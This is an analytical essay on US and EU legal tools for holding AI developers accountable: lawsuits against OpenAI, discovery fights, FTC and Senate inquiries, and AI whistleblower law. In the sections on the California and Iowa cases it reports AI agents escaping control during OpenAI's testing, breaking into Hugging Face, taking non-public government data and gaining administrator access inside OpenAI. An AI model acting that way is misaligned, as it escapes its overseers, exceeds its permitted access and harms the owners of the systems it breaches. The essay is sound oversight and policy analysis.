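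All of that concerns past conduct, and the states hardly need to discuss catastrophe to win. The Hugging Face break-in is also in the past, and the states cite it in their complaints as evidence that agents can commit computer crimes or act against their users' wishes. Iowa also brought a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which matters because a company can cause harm during testing before it has sold anything or made any promise to a customer. If the judge accepts the count, Iowa will have shown that a state can challenge how a developer runs its experiments as well as how it advertises. If the judge decides that consumer protection law covers only dealings with consumers, Iowa may have to rely on what OpenAI told the public about its tests.

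According to Hindustan Times, the states also want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models, which can help build more capable versions of themselves, unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. That order would be difficult to enforce, because an injunction has to be clear enough for the company to know what it must do, and researchers have no accepted test for whether a model is aligned. The judge would have to choose a test, appoint somebody to run it, or in effect ban the work.

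How the states pay their lawyers could also affect how hard they press for an order against self-improving models. In *Retention of Special Counsel*, the Iowa Attorney General's Office asked for permission to hire a private firm, Kibler Fowler & Cave, on a contingent fee, meaning the firm would be paid out of any money it recovered. Several states hired lawyers on the same terms to sue the tobacco companies. A contingent fee lets a small office take on a very rich defendant, but such an order would bring in no money to pay the firm. A settlement with a large payment and better protection for children would satisfy the lawyers and many voters while leaving OpenAI's research largely unchanged. OpenAI responded to the suits by saying it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

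### California and the break-in

California's case is the most closely tied to a specific failure. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco under the unfair competition law and the public-nuisance provisions of the state's Civil Code. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of deliberately leaving out or removing safeguards when it trained and experimented with its models. It also says OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, when it had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

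This is a stronger deception claim than New York had against Exxon, because a judge can compare an assurance of constant oversight with records of who was watching, without relying on a forecast of carbon prices in 2040. Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The article notes that these were not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The incidents in the complaint include agents obtaining non-public data from Australian government websites and gaining administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

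The nuisance claim looks less secure. Under California law a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the main victim in July was one company. Bonta's lawyers therefore combine several incidents and argue, according to IBTimes UK, that unsafe testing could do the public more harm than it is worth. This part of the case does depend on future risk. The lawyers also argue, in a quote reported in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that nobody knows how large the risk is because OpenAI has not been open about it. That is a reasonable answer to a company that holds most of the evidence, but it does not prove that the risk is large.

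Bonta wants OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A judge could supervise that more easily than a ban on new models, because security engineers can check whether a test network is connected to the internet. Bonta is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named companies together would owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the judge counted violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic-mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted individual communications as violations. Bonta has also asked the court to make OpenAI give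 up profits from the practices. A test that went wrong may have earned nothing by itself, so the judge would have to work out how much OpenAI gained by testing quickly and cheaply.

Pusateri told reporters that the suit appeared to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major laboratories had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This is a weak legal defence, because a company is not excused by others doing the same thing, and no other company made the promises OpenAI made about its own tests. The argument has more force as a matter of policy, since an order against one developer would leave the same danger at its rivals and might send staff and customers to them. As of mid-November, no judge had ruled on any of Bonta's claims.

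### The nonprofits' request for a freeze

Four nonprofits, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI, avoided that objection by suing five developers at once in San Francisco on 12 November. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The groups want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its most capable current model, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*.

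The groups are also relying on section 17200. They say that the companies are violating California's public policies of promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access. In 1999 the California Supreme Court held, in a case between competing businesses, that judges must tie any finding that a practice is unfair to a policy the legislature has declared, and lower courts have often applied a similar rule in other kinds of cases. The groups also cite a California law that bars AI developers from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

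As private plaintiffs, the groups must show that the companies' practices have cost them money or property. National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development* reports their claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with harms from AI. This argument would probably fail in federal court, because in 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar one from medical groups opposed to the abortion pill mifepristone. But California's highest court accepted it in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna after its staff had spent hours helping members deal with one of Aetna's policies. The court required the organisation to have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, and it did not count money spent on the lawsuit. The four groups therefore have a real chance of getting past the point at which judges dismissed the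 suits against the Large Hadron Collider.

They would then have to prove their case, which depends more on future risk than any of the others. The complaint quotes the companies' leaders at length. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that he saw a one-in-four chance that AI's future would go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilisation destruction". Tobacco plaintiffs in the 1950s had no comparable statements. But Amodei's estimate is a personal judgment, and it implies a three-in-four chance that things will not go that badly. Nobody can check it the way Supran and his colleagues checked Exxon's forecasts, and it is not tied to a particular system or date. The plaintiffs also cite incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, but only OpenAI was responsible for that one, so they need other evidence against the other four companies.

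Courts have sometimes stopped a public nuisance before it did any harm. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a chemical-waste landfill and dig up the waste already buried there. The landfill had state permits and had not poisoned anyone. But it stood above an abandoned coal mine, and experts testified that the ground would sink and let the chemicals escape, which the court thought highly probable. Justice Howard Ryan wrote separately that a judge should act on a lower probability when the possible harm is severe enough. His view would help the nonprofits a great deal, but it is one justice's opinion in another state, and the experts in that case could explain how the ground would give way.

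The freeze would also limit each company to its own best model, so a developer that had fallen behind would have to stay behind, even if its next model would be no more dangerous than the ones its rivals already sell. Developers outside the case, including those in China, could keep developing more capable models. Somebody would have to decide whether a new model that was better at biology but worse at programming counted as more capable. Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

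### Judges or legislators

In 2025 a Hawaii resident, acting on his own, asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could show that it had the safety measures it had itself called for. According to his Today Headline essay, *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the company replied that courts should stay out of the matter because regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. He answered that neither had acted, and that he had tried for two years to get a law through Hawaii's legislature without success.

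The Supreme Court took a view close to OpenAI's in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011). Several states had asked a federal judge to cap five power companies' carbon emissions as a public nuisance. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that an expert agency was better equipped to set such limits than individual judges, who cannot commission research or consult the public. A judge asked to decide how capable an AI model may become would have the same difficulty. But the states lost because Congress had already given the job to the Environmental Protection Agency under the Clean Air Act. Congress has not passed comprehensive AI rules, and no federal agency licenses the training of models.

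Californian judges can also decline a case under the unfair competition law if it would force them to make complicated economic policy. The companies could add that California's politicians have already considered the problem. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have let the attorney general sue over an imminent threat to public safety from a very large model, and the following year the state passed a law that relies mainly on disclosure. The plaintiffs could answer with the 1999 decision, in which the court distinguished conduct that the legislature has permitted from conduct that it has merely failed to forbid. The companies' stronger argument is the practical one that a statute could set one standard for every developer and pay for experts to enforce it, while ten states and four campaign groups are asking more than ten judges for different orders.

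A new federal law could also end these cases without replacing them. Democrats won back Congress in the November 2026 elections and have called for more regulation of AI. If Congress passed modest AI rules and barred the states from going further, judges might have to dismiss much of what Florida, California and the others have filed, just as federal labelling law blocked some of the Cipollone family's claims.

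## How do internal documents come out when nobody has been injured?

Elon Musk, *The New York Times* and Apple have each used a lawsuit to obtain records from OpenAI without accusing it of physically hurting anyone. Musk accused the company of misusing his donations, the newspaper accused it of copying articles, and Apple accused it of stealing designs. Courts recognise all of these as injuries, so the plaintiffs could reach discovery. Under the federal rules, each side can demand any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. A plaintiff who sues over money can therefore obtain safety files only if they are also relevant to the financial dispute.

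### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, claiming that they had betrayed a charity by turning it into a business. Thousands of pages of evidence and testimony became public in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk seeks up to $134B from OpenAI and Microsoft*, which describes papers about money and control. Brockman had wondered in his private notes what would make him a billionaire, and Musk had discussed in 2017 how to explain a for-profit arm without losing the "moral high ground".

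When the trial opened in Oakland on 27 April, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers would not let Musk's lawyers talk about the danger of AI. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told them, according to *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Associated Press, 2026). Before the jury came in one morning, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said that "we could all die" because of AI. *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026) reports that she refused to let jurors hear such statements. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Musk's side paid $5,000 an hour, did tell the jury about a list of dangers, but he was an outside expert giving opinions that anyone could have read in his books.

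The most useful testimony about safety came out because Altman's honesty was in dispute. OpenAI's board had removed him for a few days in November 2023, saying he was "not consistently candid". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time, testified in a video deposition (questioning under oath before trial) that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman*. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were among the witnesses who described concerns about his truthfulness, according to WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*.

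Murati's account matters because a developer that would mislead its own staff about a safety review might do so again with a more dangerous model. But it is one person's memory of one conversation, and it does not establish what the model could do or what the review would have found. Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, so the episode was more than eighteen months old when the public heard her describe it under oath.

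No court decided whether she was right, because on 18 May the nine jurors found unanimously, after deliberating for less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict. Musk said he would appeal, and SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) notes that an antitrust claim remained undecided.

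Musk lost his suit against OpenAI, but the evidence stayed public, as it did after Rose Cipollone's suit against the cigarette makers. Musk owned a rival AI company, and OpenAI accused him of suing to damage a competitor and of quoting its documents selectively. A rival's motives do not make a document false, but rivals have little reason to look for dangers that their own companies share.

### Twenty million conversations

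The copyright plaintiffs have obtained far more material, but the public has seen much less of it. A federal court in New York is handling 16 lawsuits together, brought by authors and by newspapers including the *Times* and the *Chicago Tribune*, over the use of their work to train ChatGPT. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the news organisations asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had kept. OpenAI offered 20 million, and they accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

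Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, and on 5 January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order to produce the whole sample. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, which permits some copying, depending partly on whether the copy competes with the original. Conversations that contain none of the plaintiffs' articles could still show whether people use ChatGPT instead of reading the news. Stein accepted that users had a real interest in privacy, but thought the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's protective order were enough to protect it.

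A protective order normally lets the other side's lawyers and experts use confidential material only for that case. Suppose one ChatGPT conversation in a million includes a serious attempt to get help with a weapon. The sample of 20 million conversations, if it is representative, would contain about 20 such attempts, and a biosecurity specialist could learn a good deal from ChatGPT's replies. But the plaintiffs' experts are looking for evidence of lost newspaper sales, and they could not simply pass those conversations on. Researchers studying chatbots and suicide would face the same restriction, and without names they could not match the conversations to death records.

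Evidence can still move from one lawsuit to another. On 22 May, four days after Musk lost, a judge told OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs the depositions of three executives from his case (Weld, 2026, *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL*). Lawyers for the families suing over chatbot deaths could ask for the same testimony, though they would have to show that it was relevant to their claims.

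The plaintiffs have also fought over what OpenAI deleted. In May 2025 Wang ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have erased, including those users had asked it to delete. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* explains that the two sides later agreed to end this duty from 26 September 2025, but OpenAI kept the conversations it had already saved. In July 2026 the *Times* and other news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting conversations. They also said it had concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's output for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If they are right, even a well-funded plaintiff with a judge's help can spend two years without knowing what evidence to request.

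American companies must usually preserve relevant records once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Wang's orders covered ChatGPT conversations, and a copyright plaintiff would have had no reason to ask her to protect the logs of a dangerous-capability test. It was therefore useful that 15 states told OpenAI, in a letter about the Hugging Face break-in, to keep those records.

### Apple and the forensic images

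Apple got a judge to act within about three months. In July 2026 it sued OpenAI, a hardware company called io Products, and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Apple alleges that Liu kept a company laptop and downloaded confidential engineering files after moving to OpenAI. After Apple sued, several other former employees contacted it to return devices they had kept, according to Mint's *Apple expands allegations against OpenAI*.

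Apple asked for documents early so that it could argue for a preliminary injunction. On 13 October Judge Edward Davila granted part of the request, calling some of Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken" (Schliep, 2026, *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*). According to TuttoTech's Italian report, *Apple-OpenAI, il giudice ordina di consegnare chat e prove sui segreti commerciali* (2026), the defendants must hand over evidence including forensic copies of devices, the guides that OpenAI's hardware group used to interview Apple staff, and messages between Liu and a colleague. Davila also allowed early depositions. He refused early access to research on batteries and metal finishes and told Apple to narrow a category of documents that he found "amorphous".

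The case is about consumer gadgets, so none of these files concerns catastrophe, but the procedure could matter more than the files. The nonprofits that want to freeze AI development are also asking for an immediate injunction, and they could argue that they need OpenAI's test records before the hearing. Davila's order suggests they would do better to ask for named reports from particular tests than for everything about safety.

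A plaintiff still needs enough evidence to get started. On 15 June Judge Rita Lin dismissed a trade-secret suit against OpenAI by Musk's company xAI because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take xAI's secrets (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*, 2026).

### Sealed and privileged papers

The Musk case went to trial, so outsiders can read Brockman's notes. If the copyright cases settle before trial, as the Character.AI case did, the public may never read the ChatGPT conversations.

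American judges presume that the public may see what lawyers file with important motions, but a company can ask them to seal trade secrets. An AI developer could claim that its training methods and the design of its safeguards are trade secrets, sometimes with good reason. A test report that explains how somebody got a model to help with a biological weapon would be dangerous to publish. The judge would have to separate such material from passages that are merely embarrassing, probably with little technical help.

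Companies often have lawyers commission the investigation after something goes wrong, so that attorney-client privilege will shield it from disclosure, but this does not always work. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia made Capital One hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, although the bank's lawyers had arranged the work. The court concluded that the bank would have ordered a similar report for business reasons anyway. An AI developer that always reviews its failed tests would be in much the same position. Privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a plaintiff could still ask an engineer under oath what an agent did.

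### Demands that need no lawsuit

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can order a company to supply documents, written answers or sworn testimony before it has sued anyone or found a victim. On 14 October 2026 it sent such demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. The agency wants documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It also wants marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. That request suggests its lawyers mean to compare what the companies promised with what they knew. CBS News adds that the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress, but the agency's own power is to question them in its investigation.

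The public may not see any of the answers. Federal law requires the FTC to keep documents it obtains this way confidential and exempts them from freedom-of-information requests, although the agency can use them in court and give them to Congress. The questions can stay secret too. The public learned what the FTC had asked OpenAI in an earlier investigation only because *The Washington Post* published a leaked copy of the 20-page demand in July 2023.

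California has moved faster. At the end of September 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to providing the information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Less than seven weeks later Bonta sued, and his complaint disclosed the 80-odd losses of control that OpenAI had reported to his office, probably in answer to his questions. That figure is better evidence of the danger of losing control of AI than anything that has emerged from the Musk, copyright or Apple cases. But it is OpenAI's own count, and the public cannot read the logs behind it.

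Congress can publish documents that a court would keep sealed. The Constitution protects members' legislative work, and in 1995 a federal appeals court relied on that protection to stop Brown & Williamson from using a subpoena to get its leaked papers back from two congressmen. So far Congress has mostly relied on voluntary requests. On 9 September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman about the Hugging Face break-in. He asked 16 questions and requested records of how OpenAI handled agents that misbehaved, with a deadline of 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*.

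Hawley's complaint was partly about an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from another research group had spent six days at OpenAI. Hawley objected that they could not question the internal model responsible for most of the attack, and that OpenAI had redacted important details, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. He also accused the company of letting the tests continue after it knew that agents were misbehaving. METR had not determined when OpenAI knew, which dated internal messages would settle.

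OpenAI could legally decline to answer the letter because it was not a subpoena. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, pointed to the report the company had already published, according to the Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), and no fuller reply appears to be public. The subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, at which METR's president, Chris Painter, asked for more disclosure of incidents and of how well safeguards work. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

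Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027, which will give them the power to issue subpoenas. They may not start with AI safety. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collected plans in late November, and many of them concern the chip maker Nvidia and its exports to China.

### The new European rules

Courts in most of continental Europe have never had discovery on the American scale. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive gives people harmed by a defective product more access to evidence. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product, a question on which American judges still disagree.

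A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. An American judge can also punish a company for withholding evidence, but the European rule sets the consequence in advance. A developer that refused to disclose its safety tests under such an order would probably lose the case.

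The directive also helps claimants when a product's complexity makes a defect, or its connection to the harm, excessively difficult to prove. They may need to show only that the defect or the connection is likely, though the company can still rebut the resulting presumption. This could spare a bereaved family having to explain how a neural network produced a particular sentence.

But the claimant must already have suffered damage, which means death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or the loss of personal data. Fear of a future catastrophe does not count. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use these rules. A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. If an experimental model escaped from a laboratory and injured someone, its developer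 could argue that it had not released the model.

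## What can insiders reveal, and what protects them?

An employee can reveal what a company knows before a judge orders discovery or a regulator issues a subpoena. The staff who train and test an AI model would probably notice a new danger first. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that a powerful model could do serious harm during training, or while only its developer's staff were using it. Outsiders who test models after release would be too late to prevent that harm.

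An insider can supply much of what legal discovery would, such as test results, the dates on which managers saw them, and the names of the people who decided to carry on. METR's researchers could not determine when OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in, but an employee with the right messages could. An insider also knows which records exist and could tell investigators what to ask for.

No insider can prove that an unprecedented disaster will happen, just as nobody in 1982 could have proved that Exxon's forecasts were right. A researcher's report that colleagues fear human extinction is good evidence that they do, but much weaker evidence that the fear is justified.

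David Lochridge's warning about the *Titan* submersible was right, but it did not prevent the disaster. He ran marine operations at OceanGate, which built the submersible to visit the wreck of the *Titanic*. In January 2018 he reported that the company had not properly tested the carbon-fibre hull. OceanGate fired him, he complained to the federal workplace-safety agency, and OceanGate sued him. He dropped the complaint in a settlement later that year. In June 2023 the submersible imploded on a dive, killing all five people aboard. Coast Guard investigators concluded in 2025 that the safety agency had missed a chance to intervene early because it handled his complaint slowly.

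### Thirty whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) includes Lochridge's case. The cases are a random sample from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one compiled by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, and the other on Wikipedia. They date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Researching each one typically took between an hour and a half and three hours, using interviews, press reports and academic work. Where information was missing, Beri and Baker give a range, in which the lower figure counts only confirmed cases and the higher one adds every unknown case.

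Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation (17 confirmed cases and three possible ones). Employers or others harassed at least 27%, and at least 20% lost their jobs unjustly. Four people received death threats, three of them employees of private companies. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57%, but it helped 17–30%. Erin Brockovich, who investigated a Californian utility for a law firm, was among those it helped, and she received $2.5 million when the case settled.

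Half of the 30 insiders first reported the problem inside their organisation. At least 83% made their last report to someone outside it, which suggests that the internal reports had often achieved little. The most common deterrents, each affecting at least 40% of the group, were the social consequences of speaking out, fear of retaliation, and doubt that anyone would act.

At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, at least 10 also seemed to hold a grudge, and 8 had a financial motive. Whistleblowers have reason to describe themselves as principled, so Beri and Baker compared their accounts with other people's and considered the incentives of colleagues who had stayed silent. They also cite a study of 26 people who had reported drug companies through lawsuits that could pay them a share of the money recovered. The group's main motives were integrity, justice and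 altruism, and half had stress-related health problems.

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers, but their cases provide little evidence about the effect of rewards, since only four people used a procedure that could have led to one. A review of experiments provides better evidence. It found that payment makes people more likely to report wrongdoing, though results were mixed on whether money weakens moral reasons for speaking up. Beri and Baker also point to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information brings in. It recovered more than $4 billion through this programme between 2010 and 2023.

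A whistleblower's percentage of a penalty is worth little if the penalty is small. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, caps most penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be $300,000. Sam Altman has claimed that Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Beri and Baker therefore want penalties that grow with what a company gains by breaking the law, or a larger share for the whistleblower.

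They also recommend anonymous reporting, although only four of the 30 sought anonymity. The authorities later identified two of them, the leakers Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner. The number is probably low because a list of famous whistleblowers will seldom include people who kept their names secret.

The same problem affects the retaliation rate, though it is hard to say in which direction. A dramatic punishment helps make a whistleblower famous, which would push the figure up, but the lists leave out anyone silenced by threats, which would push it down. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they included only successful reports, though "successful" hardly fits Lochridge's case. These cases cannot show why one employee spoke up when another in the same office did not. With only 30 people, each case changes the rate by more than three percentage points. The group also only partly resembles the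 staff of an AI company, because 43% of the organisations were part of a government and a fifth of the cases came from intelligence, where leaking can be a crime. The study is good evidence that retaliation is common, but it cannot reliably establish the exact rate.

### Warnings from inside the AI companies

The most effective disclosure so far concerned employment contracts. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never actually taken anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to take them. Anyone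 could read the contracts, so nobody had to rely on a former employee's word. Within days, OpenAI released former employees from the terms.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. They asked the companies to drop bans on criticism about risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the dangers the signatories feared were not yet regulated.

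The letter itself disclosed few new facts, but Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. Mira Murati later testified about the same kind of lapse, a model skipping safety review. In both cases an outsider could have checked whether a particular approval existed.

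The next month *The Washington Post* reported on a complaint to the SEC. The whistleblowers' lawyers alleged that OpenAI's agreements had made employees give up their right to whistleblower rewards and ask the company's permission before speaking to regulators. SEC rules forbid companies to obstruct such reports, and in 2023 the agency had fined the hedge fund D. E. Shaw $10 million over similar agreements. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The SEC could have checked this complaint by reading the contracts, without judging how dangerous any AI model was. The agency does not appear to have announced any penalty.

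Most of the later departures came with judgments that may have changed people's minds but gave investigators little to check. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI and was frightened by the pace of AI development. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril, but he did not accuse the company of a specific breach. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which the company had already announced.

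On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). He had worked at the two companies for a total of three years, although the headline suggests that he spent all three at Anthropic. He had been at Anthropic for four months, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

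Coxon mainly disclosed what his colleagues believed. He said that executives who sounded measured in the press were frightened in private, and that people at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time" for humanity. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), confirmed part of this. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he replied publicly that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. This was less new than the reaction to it implied, since Anthropic's chief executive had already given worse odds of a very bad outcome.

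Coxon told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he was worried about what the pressure to win would lead to. He did not report a falsified test or a broken promise. He also told *The Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, a prediction nobody can check in time for the answer to be useful.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares were due to vest. He still owns OpenAI stock, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*, so he stood to lose money if his warning hurt that company too. His finances make it unlikely that he was trying to make AI products seem powerful, which sceptics have long suspected is why AI companies talk about extinction. This is evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the future.

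### California's law

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it also protects some whistleblowers. Under the section of the Labor Code reproduced by FindLaw, a developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such a report. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists but does not have to show that the company broke any law. The law therefore protects reports of lawful but dangerous conduct, which partly answers the complaint in the 2024 letter.

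The protection is narrow. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, this could mean a large share of a company's staff or only a few people on its safety team, and a court may have to decide. Other employees are protected only when they report violations of the law, including SB 53 itself. Contractors have no protection, even though companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Legislators removed them from the bill before it passed, according to a California Assembly analysis.

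Second, the danger must amount to a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. LawAI notes that an employee who expected 49 deaths would not meet this threshold, whereas New York protects people who report a serious danger to a single person. Employees would find it hard to estimate casualties from an event that has never happened, and the threshold might discourage them from trying.

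Third, the law protects only reports made to certain people. An employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but not to newspapers or on social media. If a researcher still employed at Anthropic had published what Coxon published, this section of the law probably would not have protected them, even if they had counted as a covered employee.

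Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share reports with directors every quarter. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but LawAI points out that an employee who had good faith without reasonable cause could lose protection if the company identified them.

An employee who sues over retaliation needs only to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing anyway. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. The state can fine the company at most $10,000, which would not deter a company of that size, so the threat of a private lawsuit matters more.

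The attorney general's power to act on a warning about lawful conduct is less clear. LawAI found no clear mandate for him to intervene when nobody has broken the law. Rob Bonta's public-nuisance suit against OpenAI may help settle this, since he is asking a court to treat unsafe testing as unlawful in itself.

### The federal bill and the European rules

No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Employees can use the SEC's general whistleblower programme to report that their company has misled investors, but a danger is not securities fraud if the company has described it accurately.

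Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a security weakness, a violation of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The last category would include lawful but dangerous conduct, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Whistleblowers could report to Congress, the Justice Department or a supervisor. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's summary of the bill, *S. 1792*.

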